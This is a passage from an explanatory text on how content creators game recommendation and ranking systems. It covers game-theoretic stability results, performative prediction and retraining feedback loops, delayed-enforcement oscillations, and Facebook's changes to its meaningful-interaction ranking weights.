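Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, wanted a rule that was both fair to creators and stable, meaning that it guaranteed a pure equilibrium. They considered a rule fair if it never shows users items that are worthless to them, gives equally good items equal chances, favours the best item over the others, and bases each user's recommendations on that user alone. They proved that a rule that always shows something cannot meet all four conditions and also be stable.

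Their proof uses a version of rock, paper, scissors. Suppose two podcasters can each cover news, sport or music, and three listeners would get the following satisfaction from each topic:

| | Ana | Ben | Cai |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sport | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Music | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under winner-takes-all, sport beats news by two listeners to one, music beats sport and news beats music. Whoever is losing can always switch to the topic that beats her rival's, so the podcasters never settle. However, the 2024 paper by Madmon and colleagues cites an earlier model in which creators choose from a list of topics and always settle under winner-takes-all.

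Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's solution is the Shapley mediator, which takes its name from the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain according to what each person contributed. For each user, the platform draws a random number between 0 and 1. It discards every item whose satisfaction is below that number, then picks one of the rest at random. If none is left, it shows nothing. With $N$ items in order of satisfaction from $\sigma^1$ (lowest) to $\sigma^N$, and $\sigma^0 = 0$, the item in place $k$ appears with probability

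$$\sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac{\sigma^m - \sigma^{m-1}}{N-m+1}$$

If one podcaster covers news and the other sport, Cai hears news with probability 0.5/2 = 0.25 and sport with probability 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Ana hears sport half the time and nothing the other half. Each podcaster expects 1.25 listeners with any two different topics and 0.75 if both choose the same one, so they stop switching once their topics differ. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz proved that the Shapley mediator always produces a potential game, so any sequence of better responses ends.

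Stability doesn't help the listeners in this case. When the podcasters cover two different topics, listeners' total satisfaction is 2.5 under winner-takes-all, however often the podcasters switch. It is 2.125 under the Shapley mediator, because the platform sometimes shows the worse item or nothing. Users do gain in another of the paper's examples, where a creator can make either an item that narrowly wins two users or one that a single user would love. Winner-takes-all leads her to make the first. Under the Shapley mediator, she makes the second item instead, and total satisfaction rises from 2 to 2.145.

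In the worst case, both the Shapley mediator and winner-takes-all can fall short of the best possible outcome for users without limit. The Shapley mediator looks better when users prefer to see nothing, as with advertisements that interrupt an app. According to the paper's numerical calculations, the best possible satisfaction is then at most 1.76 times what users get under the Shapley mediator, while the shortfall under winner-takes-all still has no limit.

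### What people did in ranking contests

Unlike the bloggers and podcasters above, the 52 students in contests run by Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) for *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* did not know exactly how ranking worked. They wrote pages of up to 150 words for 31 search queries, such as "cheap internet" and "used car parts". Five or six students competed for each query over eight rounds, and ranking well earned them extra credit in an exam. After each round they saw their rivals' pages and the ranking, but never the formula.

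Creators whose pages kept losing tended to copy the winners. The researchers looked at pages that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, and measured features such as the share of query words they contained. The pages generally moved towards the winners' level on a feature, whether they started above or below it. A statistical model without access to the ranking formula could use these changes to predict which former loser would win next. It labelled 88% of pages correctly, compared with 75% for labelling every page a loser.

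Copying the last winner is sensible when creators don't know exactly what the ranking rewards. Suppose a page that uses the query twice loses to one that uses it six times. If there is a single best number, and scores fall steadily on either side of it, that number must be above two, so moving up towards six is safer than moving down. Raifer and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, moving towards the last winner minimises a loser's worst possible regret, provided that edits carry a small penalty. Winners should leave their pages unchanged, and in the contests they tended to do so.

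This resembles the bloggers' climb but not their fall, because the students had no essay they would rather have published, so a winner had little reason to go back. Most students never held first place for more than three rounds in a row, and eight rounds are too few to tell whether the pages would eventually have settled.

Judges generally found fewer of the pages relevant as the contest went on. Competition may not be the only cause, because the organisers changed the contest while it was running. From the second round they told students to make their pages different from a sample page, and changed the ranking to reward this. Some students responded by adding irrelevant material. From the fifth round the organisers also raised the reward for first place and gave nothing below third.

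### Diversity against stability

If losers copy winners, search results become more alike. Ranking for variety, which Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025) studied in *Search results diversification in competitive search*, can reduce this copying. But Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* that it can also leave creators with no equilibrium.

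They analysed two established methods, both of which fill the results page from the top down. The first, xQuAD, rewards an item for covering parts of the query that the items above it have missed. For an item $i$, its score is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_a[s_i^a] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_a\Bigl[s_i^a \prod_{j \text{ above}} (1-s_j^a)\Bigr]$$

Here $s_i^a$ is the item's relevance to aspect $a$ of the query, such as the price or the colour of a phone. $\mathbb{E}_a$ is an average over the aspects users care about, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between relevance and coverage. The second method, xMMR, penalises an item for resembling one already on the page.

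If users' interests are spread symmetrically around an average, xQuAD produces a stable equilibrium in which every creator publishes the same page, aimed at that average. If interests are lopsided, there may be no equilibrium. For example, with three creators, if 75% of users want position 0 and 25% want position 1, some creator can always gain by moving its page. With two creators, xMMR produces an equilibrium in which the pages differ, but with three there may be no equilibrium even when interests are symmetric.

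These methods rank items by one quantity, but creators' payoffs depend on another. In the xQuAD game, a creator's payoff is only the coverage part of the score, which is the value her page adds beyond the pages ranked above it. The ranking also counts relevance, so the highest-ranked page may not be the one that adds the most value.

Reinman and colleagues propose ranking by the creator's payoff, which they call utility-induced ranking. For xQuAD, this means dropping the first term. We can then think of creators as choosing in turn. In the 75/25 case, the first creator does best at 0.25, the average of what users want. Her page serves the majority well, so most of the unmet demand is at 1, and the second creator does best at 0.75. The third does best at 0.25 again, and none of them can gain by moving.

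The researchers proved that this approach always gives at least one equilibrium. In their simulations of better responses with up to ten creators, every run reached one. However, an equilibrium isn't necessarily diverse. The repaired xQuAD makes all creators publish the same page when interests are symmetric, while the repaired xMMR always keeps the pages different.

The repair requires creators to earn exactly what their items add for users. In the clickbait game, creators earned from engagement that brought viewers little or no benefit. A platform in that position could not apply the repair just by changing its ranking formula. It would first need to measure how much viewers benefit and make creators' rewards depend on that.

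### Stable and useless

The easiest way to stop creators from cycling is to rank them without regard to what they publish. If the search engine picked one of the two soup pages at random, both bloggers would publish their essays and never change them, but the pages would have zero relevance to readers. Random ranking was often better for viewers in the clickbait game because it discouraged gaming. In the soup example, all the effort goes into giving readers what they want, so discouraging it can only hurt them.

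A milder version of this problem arises when a platform adds a lot of randomness to its recommendations. Hron and colleagues proved that, with enough randomness, creators come close to an equilibrium by all making the same thing for the average user. Less randomness encourages them to specialise. Acharya and colleagues found more specialisation and more engagement under stricter rules.

Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) proved in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* that putting the most relevant page first can be sub-optimal once page authors respond to the ranking. According to Reinman and colleagues, this is because such a ranking reduces the range of topics authors write about. A platform therefore has to check separately whether creators settle and whether users are well served.

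### When the target moves

Most of these guarantees assume that creators know what users want. Madmon and colleagues defend this assumption for specialists in a small niche. Hron and colleagues argue that successful YouTube creators come close to this knowledge through audience statistics and trial and error. A page also usually has to serve more than one query, and Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024) proved in *Competitive Retrieval* that an equilibrium need not exist when authors compete for several queries at once. The result on no-regret learners is more robust here because it allows for any mixture of demands.

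The models also hold users' tastes fixed. Under the linear rule, slow changes in taste caused by something outside the platform would do little harm. If readers' favourite position moved by 0.1, each blogger's best position would move by about 0.045 in the same direction, and the bloggers would settle there instead. But recommendations may also change what people want, as in the interest-drift model. Users' tastes then depend on what creators publish, and the proof that creators will settle no longer applies.

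Whether creators settle or cycle can also depend on whether they take turns changing topics. Suppose two baking channels each do better if they cover different things, and both currently cover bread. This is a potential game, and if only one channel switches to cake, neither gains by changing topic again. If both switch in the same week, they are still competing, and if both then switch back, the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Real creators don't take turns, although they rarely switch at exactly the same time either.

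Finally, a potential function applies to only one ranking rule. When the platform changes the rule, creators start moving towards a different maximum, and moves that were profitable last month may now lose money. If the platform updates the rule faster than creators can settle, it can keep them moving indefinitely, even if they would have settled under any single version.

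## How retraining and late enforcement cause oscillation

So far the ranking rule has stayed fixed while creators adjusted to it. On a real platform, the ranking model and the rules change too. Whether all these adjustments shrink or grow over time depends on how strongly and how late each party reacts.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose deployment changes the data on which engineers later retrain them. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A recommender's forecasts affect views in the same way.

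Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the data that arise when a company uses a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's error on one record $z$. Retraining picks the model that best fits the data its predecessor produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining gives the same model again. This is the ranking model's half of an equilibrium.

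One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, can be applied to thumbnails. Suppose a ranking model predicts a probability of $\tfrac12+\theta$ that a viewer will finish a video with a dramatic thumbnail. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + 0.1 + 0.2\,\theta$, because creators put more work into whichever style the ranking favours. For plain thumbnails, the signs are reversed. Retraining then gives $\theta_{t+1} = 0.1 + 0.2\,\theta_t$. Starting from 0, $\theta$ moves to 0.1, 0.12 and 0.124, and settles at 0.125, where the predicted probability for dramatic thumbnails matches the true one at 62.5%.

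A model with $\theta = 0.167$ would have a lower average error. It would predict that 66.7% of viewers finish, when 63.3% would. The forecast is slightly too high, but it makes viewers easier to predict by pushing them further towards one outcome. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable model and the one with the lowest error are close together when the data respond weakly to the model's predictions. Neither model is necessarily good for viewers, since the error measures only how well the platform predicts what they do.

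### How strong a response retraining can absorb

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, $\beta$ limits how strongly a shift in the data pulls on the model, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. If two copies of the system start with different models, each retraining multiplies the distance between them by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is therefore an upper limit on the loop gain. When a model predicts a single number and its mistakes are measured by squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1$.

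The condition applies to the size of the response, whatever its direction. Suppose viewers tire of dramatic thumbnails as the ranking promotes them, so that $\theta_{t+1} = 0.1 - 0.5\,\theta_t$. Starting from 0, $\theta_t$ goes to 0.1, 0.05, 0.075 and so on, and settles at about 0.067. If the coefficient were −1 instead of −0.5, $\theta_t$ would alternate between 0 and 0.1 forever.

A sudden response to a model's predictions can prevent the model from settling. Suppose a model predicts the share of new videos with misleading thumbnails, and a prediction of 50% or more makes staff check every upload. If the model predicts 100%, the checks deter every creator from using misleading thumbnails, and the true share is zero. The retrained model predicts zero, the checks stop, every creator uses misleading thumbnails, and the next model predicts 100% again. Perdomo and colleagues use the same alternation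 between one and zero to show that a stable model may not exist. Always predicting exactly 50% gives the smallest error, which is 50 percentage points.

They also proved that each condition is necessary. For example, if the error function is a straight line, $\gamma$ is zero and nothing holds the model near its best fit. Retraining can then make the model jump between −1 and 1 indefinitely, however weakly the data respond to it.

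Researchers tested the theory by simulating borrowers who adjust their finances to look creditworthy, using 18,357 real credit records. Retraining the model converged within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. In a version with only two features, the strong response produced oscillation. The researchers assumed how borrowers would react to the model.

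They also tried small, gradual updates in place of full retraining. These updates converged even for some responses that were too strong for the theorem to guarantee convergence. A platform that doesn't meet such a condition may therefore still be stable, though its stability isn't guaranteed.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that this framework replaces agents' payoffs with an assumption about how smoothly the data respond. It therefore needs no theory of what people want, which makes it more general than the models of competing creators, but it does not show how large $\varepsilon$ is on YouTube.

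### Several learners and the reflexivity matrix

A platform has several parties that learn from one another. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, extended the single-learner condition to this case in October 2026. In each round of their model, every learner retrains at the same time on data that all of them have influenced. For each pair of learners, the researchers define

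$$\Gamma_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\mu_i}$$

$a_{ij}$ bounds how much a change by learner $j$ can disturb learner $i$'s training problem. $\mu_i$ corresponds to $\gamma$ and measures how strongly learner $i$'s own objective keeps it from moving. So $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the most that $i$ will move when $j$ moves by one unit. The values $\Gamma_{ij}$ form the reflexivity matrix, which has a row and a column for each learner.

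The matrix's spectral radius, $\rho(\Gamma)$, is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per round in the long run if every learner responds as strongly as the matrix allows. Mahrous and Di Pietro proved that if $\rho(\Gamma)$ is below 1, there is exactly one equilibrium and the learners converge to it from any starting point. The total loss from being out of step along the way is also bounded, however long the process runs. With one learner, the condition reduces to that of Perdomo and colleagues.

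Their result for a radius above 1 is narrower. They constructed a family of systems in which learners must work out from noisy observations which of two situations they are in. The closer the radius is to 1, the further apart the two possible equilibria are and the noisier the observations. With a radius of 1.01, no method can reliably tell the situations apart within 50 rounds, even if a single learner has every observation, and the expected loss keeps growing at a steady rate. This proves that no guarantee can cover all systems with a radius above 1, but many of them may still settle.

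### A ring of ranking, creators and moderation

Mahrous and Di Pietro do not discuss content platforms, so the following application and its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose creators respond to ranking, moderation responds to creators, and ranking responds to moderation. A one-unit change in ranking moves creators by 0.5 units. A one-unit change in creators' behaviour moves moderation by 0.8, and a one-unit change in moderation moves ranking by 2.0. With the rows and columns in the order ranking, creators, moderation, the matrix and its radius are

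$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 2.0\\ 0.5 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0.8 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(\Gamma) = \sqrt[3]{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 2.0} \approx 0.93$$

A disturbance of 100 units in ranking moves creators by 50, which moves moderation by 40, which moves ranking by 80. The disturbance shrinks by a fifth in one trip round the ring, even though the link from moderation to ranking doubles it. If creators become more responsive and their gain rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the same disturbance returns as 112. The product of the three gains is then 1.12 and the spectral radius about 1.04, so the disturbance grows with each trip.

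Only the product of the responses matters here, and it does not depend on the arbitrary units used for each response. If staff counted rule changes in batches of ten, the 0.8 would become 0.08 and the 2.0 would become 20, but the product would still be 0.8. An older test by Narang and colleagues (2023) requires the squares of all the responses to add up to less than 1. In this ring they add up to 4.89, so that test could not have shown that the ring settles. Mahrous and Di Pietro use a ring of equal responses to make the same comparison.

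Moderation usually counteracts what creators do, which makes the ring a balancing loop, so a change reverses sign on each pass. If the gains around the ring multiply to 0.8 in size, a change of 100 becomes −80, then 64, then −51, and the oscillation dies out. If they multiply to 1.12, the same change becomes −112, then 125, then −140, and the oscillation grows.

The matrix records only the size of each response, so it can give a false alarm when a system has several loops. Suppose ranking in the original ring also reinforces itself and carries 0.3 of each change into its next update. The spectral radius rises from 0.93 to 1.04, so the guarantee no longer holds. But if moderation counteracts the change, it partly cancels this reinforcement, and disturbances still shrink by about 2% per round.

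A platform with a radius just below 1 is stable in theory, but disturbances may fade slowly and small errors could accumulate, leaving it far from equilibrium. At 0.93, it takes more than 90 rounds to reduce a disturbance to a thousandth of its size, and at 0.99 it takes nearly 700. Mahrous and Di Pietro showed that if each retraining misses its target by up to some fixed amount, the system may end up as far as $1/(1-\alpha)$ times that amount from equilibrium, where $\alpha$ is the factor by which disturbances shrink each round. At 0.93, this is about 14 times the error.

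### When fast updates produce chaos

Retraining that fails to settle does not always repeat a regular cycle. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners who all try to predict the same outcome and influence it by acting on their predictions, as investment funds do when they trade on price forecasts. Two quantities determine what happens. The update rate $\eta$ is how much each learner adjusts in response to its latest errors. The collective influence $L$ is the sum of the learners' effects on the outcome.

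In the paper's simulation, each learner divides its attention between two signals and gives the first one a weight $p$ between 0 and 1. If all the learners start with the same weight, it changes according to

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t}{p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\alpha(p_t - 0.7)}}, \qquad \alpha = 20\,\eta\,(1+L)$$

Near the equilibrium of 0.7, each update multiplies the remaining gap by $1 - 0.21\alpha$. If $L$ is 14 and $\eta$ is 0.01, this factor is 0.37, so the learners settle quickly. If $\eta$ is 0.05, the factor is −2.15, so each update overshoots by more than twice the gap it was correcting. A run that starts at 0.20 then goes to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and never settles. A run that starts at 0.21 stays close to the first run initially, but after nine updates one is at 0.59 and the other at 0.45.

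Piliouras and Yu proved that this system can be chaotic in the sense defined by the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. A Li–Yorke chaotic system has an uncountably infinite set of starting points from which any two runs repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other, but also keep separating by at least some fixed distance. A tiny error in measuring the system's current state can therefore make long-range forecasts useless. Some runs may still fall into a regular cycle, because the definition doesn't require every starting point to belong to the set.

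For any fixed influence, the learners converge if their update rates are low enough, under some technical conditions. But however low a fixed update rate is, the system becomes chaotic once collective influence passes a certain level. In the simulation, with $\eta$ at 0.05, the equilibrium becomes unstable when $L$ passes about 8.5. Adding learners raises $L$, so a market can become unstable just because more participants join, even if everyone updates cautiously.

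On a platform, the ranking model, the advertising model and creators' analytics tools may all learn from the same clicks. If they react like the learners in the theoretical model, testing each separately could miss an instability that appears only when they run together. Engagement could also fluctuate wildly without a change in viewers' tastes or an outside event. The proof of chaos assumes that the learners start from the same model and update at the same rate, which makes them overshoot together. More varied learners might partly cancel out one another's errors.

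### What a late correction does

Moderators can cause oscillation even if they respond sensibly to the evidence they have. Let $x_t$ be excess gaming, meaning the amount by which gaming in month $t$ exceeds its equilibrium level. Without intervention it stays where it is. Each month, staff tighten or loosen enforcement enough to change it by a fraction $k$ of the excess in their latest report, which is a month old:

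$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}$$

Suppose excess gaming is 100 in each of the first two months. Negative numbers mean gaming is below equilibrium, for example because creators avoid even harmless exaggeration.

| Month | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | −100 | −140 |
| 4 | 44 | −25 | −100 | −116 |
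| 5 | 32 | −25 | 0 | 52 |
| 6 | 23 | −12.5 | 100 | 191 |
| 7 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 129 |

With $k = 0.2$, gaming falls steadily. With $k = 0.5$, it reaches equilibrium in month 3, but staff are still using the month 2 figure of 50, so they tighten enforcement again and overshoot before the oscillation dies out. With $k = 1$, staff try to remove all the reported excess at once, and the same six-month cycle repeats indefinitely. With $k = 1.2$, each swing is larger than the last.

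If staff had up-to-date figures, $k = 1$ would solve the problem in a single month. The delay turns an ideal correction into a permanent cycle. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, gives the exact limit for a delay of $d$ periods, which earlier mathematicians had derived:

$$0 < k < 2\cos\frac{d\,\pi}{2d+1}$$

The table also shows the strongest correction that avoids overshoot and the cycle length at the limit. The correction follows from the same equation.

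| Delay (months) | No overshoot up to k = | Settles if k is below | Length of cycle at the limit (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 26 |

If enforcement takes six months to respond, as in the earlier example of misleading thumbnails, removing a quarter of the reported excess each month is enough to keep the system oscillating. Each cycle would last more than two years, so staff could mistake more than a year of decline for lasting success.

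Delay can also cause oscillation inside the software that trains a model. When many computers share the work, some of them calculate corrections from an out-of-date copy of the model. *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024) derives an approximation in which the outcome depends on the strength of the correction multiplied by the delay. If the product is below about 0.37, the model converges without oscillating. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it oscillates but still converges, and above 1.57 it diverges. Halving the delay therefore allows a correction about twice as strong.

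Delay is less dangerous if gaming fades without intervention. Suppose 40% of the excess would disappear each month anyway, because viewers learn to ignore the trick, and staff remove another 30% of an old reported figure:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.6\,x_t - 0.3\,x_{t-d}$$

A theorem in *Pantograph Difference Equations* (2026) guarantees that such a system settles whatever the delay if the absolute values of its two coefficients add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 0.9. The delay can even vary, as long as newer reports eventually replace old ones. The guarantee doesn't cover the first example, where the sum exceeds 1 for any positive $k$ because gaming never fades by itself. Enforcement delays are therefore most concerning when moderators fight tricks that would keep working if left alone.

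### Incentives and trust that chase each other

Oscillation can also arise without a reporting delay, if creators' behaviour gradually changes the conditions that made it profitable. In a fishery, for example, the reward for heavy fishing depends on how many fish are left, which depends on how many people have been fishing heavily. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* uses this example to introduce a general theory of such systems. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016) presented an earlier version of the theory in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*.

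Their model describes a shared resource that some people conserve and others exploit. On a video platform, the resource could be viewers' trust in titles. Let $x$ be the share of creators who write honest titles, and let $n$ be the level of trust, from 0 to 1. In this reading, the equations are

$$s\,\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,\bigl[r_H(x,n) - r_C(x,n)\bigr], \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = n(1-n)\,\bigl[a\,x - (1-x)\bigr]$$

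Here $r_H$ and $r_C$ are the payoffs from honest titles and clickbait, so creators drift towards whichever has the higher payoff. The number $a$ is how fast honest creators build trust relative to how fast clickbait creators destroy it, and $s$ determines how quickly creators change compared with trust. If $a$ is 2, trust rises whenever more than a third of creators are honest.

Suppose clickbait earns creators more when trust is high, because viewers will click on anything, and honest titles earn more when trust is low. If trust starts low and most titles are clickbait, creators switch to honest titles and trust recovers. Clickbait then becomes more profitable again, so it spreads and destroys that trust. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons. Creators' payoffs determine whether the cycle dies out.

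If the payoffs at high and low trust are mirror images, the cycle repeats with whatever size it had at the start. Otherwise, the outcome depends on four differences in payoff. When trust is at its lowest, let $H_C$ be the extra amount an honest creator earns if everyone else uses clickbait, and $H_H$ the extra amount if everyone else is honest. When trust is at its highest, let $C_C$ and $C_H$ be the advantage of clickbait in the same two situations. The system settles at an intermediate level of trust if

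$$\frac{H_C}{H_H} > \frac{C_C}{C_H}$$

If the inequality is reversed, the swings grow. The platform then spends longer and longer near each extreme before jumping to the next.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, $H_C$ is 0.25, $H_H$ is 1.5, $C_C$ is 0.25 and $C_H$ is 0.5. The ratios $H_C/H_H$ and $C_C/C_H$ are 0.17 and 0.5, so the swings grow. Raising $H_C$ above 0.75 would be enough to settle the system. That means rewarding the first creators who return to honest titles while trust is low and everyone else is still using clickbait. Rewarding creators only after most have reformed would raise $H_H$ and make the cycle harder to stop.

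Changing $s$ does not affect whether the system settles. Weitz and colleagues varied it a hundredfold in one case that settled and one that did not, and neither outcome changed. Slowness differs from the delay that was decisive in the moderation example. Creators in the trust model respond to the present level of trust, even if it changes slowly, while the moderators respond to a level that may no longer exist. Weitz and colleagues caution that the speed of a slow part does matter in some other systems.

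Lin and Weitz (2019), in *Spatial Interactions and Oscillatory Tragedies of the Commons*, also found the oscillation in simulations of individuals who make partly random choices, so it doesn't depend on treating creators as a smooth, infinitely large crowd. *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons* adds inspections and punishment, and its simulations produce a similar cycle. When the resource is plentiful, inspection and punishment are weak, so people exploit it more until it runs low. A platform could fall into the same pattern if it cut its moderation staff whenever complaints became rare.

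### Where real platforms depart from the models

Platforms violate the assumption of smooth response most obviously. YouTube's threshold of 1,000 subscribers is one example, and the attention cliff is another. Near such a cliff, a tiny change in the model or the rules can change behaviour a lot, so no small value of $\varepsilon$ describes the response. The total response may still be fairly smooth when many creators are at different distances from the cliff.

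The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues also requires a model's error to be bowl-shaped as a function of its parameters, but ranking models are usually neural networks, whose error generally has many dips. Two networks with very different parameters can also make identical predictions. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) therefore define the problem so that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This is closer to how a platform works, because creators and viewers react to the ranking and never see the model's parameters.

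The basic framework of performative prediction assumes that the distribution of data depends only on the model currently deployed. A company that deployed the same model in January and again in July would get the same distribution both times. On a real platform, viewers who followed new accounts in the spring still follow them in July, and creators who learned a trick still know it. Viewers and creators can therefore respond differently to the same model each time, and a model that was stable in January may not be stable in July.

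Mahrous and Di Pietro also keep the reflexivity matrix fixed and make every learner retrain in the same round. Ranking models may update every hour while rules take months, and each new rule changes how strongly creators respond to ranking, so the ring could have a radius of 0.93 this year and 1.04 the next. The matrix's entries are also hard to estimate, because each one describes how a learner would have responded to something another learner did not do. The mathematics can't establish whether any real platform goes through these cycles.

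The moderation example leaves out the limits on gaming and the foresight of staff. Gaming can't fall below zero, so real swings could not keep growing as they do with $k = 1.2$. Staff who know that last month's rule has yet to take effect can allow for it before they tighten enforcement again. With $k = 1$, staff who subtracted the correction already under way would reach equilibrium in month 2 and stay there.

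## Facebook's changes to ranking weights and demotion rules

Leaked documents, press reports and the company's own publications cover several rounds of the feedback loop at Facebook. They give detailed information about the changes made by Facebook's parent company (called Meta since October 2021), but much less about how creators responded.

### Points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced that ranking would favour posts that start conversations, especially between friends and relatives. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, warned that the change would reduce the exposure of Pages, the public profiles of publishers, businesses and politicians. Pages whose posts drew few comments or reactions could lose the most, while those whose posts got friends talking would lose less. Publishers could infer that they needed more comments,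 but Mosseri added that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

Zuckerberg said the change would improve users' well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that the company had a second motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people would eventually stop using Facebook.

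Facebook measured its success with a points system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. To help set the multipliers, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries, according to a CNN report on KVIA's website. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

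Before multipliers, 34 significant comments counted for more than 1,000 likes, and an angry comment could count as much as a kind one.

In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. In written answers to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Meta (2023) put the drop in time spent at 50 million hours a day and called the change a success because it improved people's experience. However, when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

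### How publishers and parties reacted

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of them. His example, a BuzzFeed list of things white people say, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

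BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But political parties made similar complaints to Facebook. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the ranking change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard the same kind of complaint from parties in Taiwan and India.

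The Polish figure is the most direct evidence that creators changed what they posted, but it is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for a nasty campaign. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a count by the security company Constella Intelligence, in which insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. That period began after clashes over Catalan independence and before the ranking change, so the rise may have had little to do with Facebook.

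Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) covers data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on divisive topics were more prominent a year after the change. This could be because publishers wrote more such articles, or because ranking gave more exposure to ones they would have written anyway.

### Cutting the weights

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions, including "angry", in 2016. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article, used internal documents to trace how ranking counted them. The table gives the value of a reaction in likes:

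| Reaction | 2017 | 2018 | 2020, before September | From September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Love, sad | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |

A Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could encourage spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. That July, a proposal began circulating to count several reactions as a single like, or as nothing, but the company dropped it at the last minute. Facebook decided to stop counting angry reactions fourteen months after the proposal.

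Despite the delay, there is no sign that Facebook overshot. It only lowered the weight on the anger reaction, and a spokesperson said in October 2021 that the weight was still zero.

After the final cut, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were as active on Facebook as before. This is evidence that the weight affected what users saw, but it doesn't show whether creators also made fewer infuriating posts.

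In the September 2020 revision, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push items up the feed.

Some of Facebook's demotions failed because post scores had no upper limit, as a data scientist discovered in 2019. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its software considered harmful. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion. Half a billion is still enough to reach the top of a feed, and a creator whose post stays there after a demotion has no reason to tone it down.

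Reshare ranking was harder to change because doing so could reduce engagement. A part of the formula called "downstream MSI" raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment or share. Early tests showed that reducing it for posts on civic and health topics also reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more broadly but would not launch it if it substantially reduced MSI, so the fix was judged by the same measure that had caused the problem.

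In August 2021, almost three years after Peretti's email, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. The expansion followed both user surveys and criticism over the attack on the US Capitol that January. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a decline in news visibility over the following years to Facebook's ranking changes.

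### Facebook's reply

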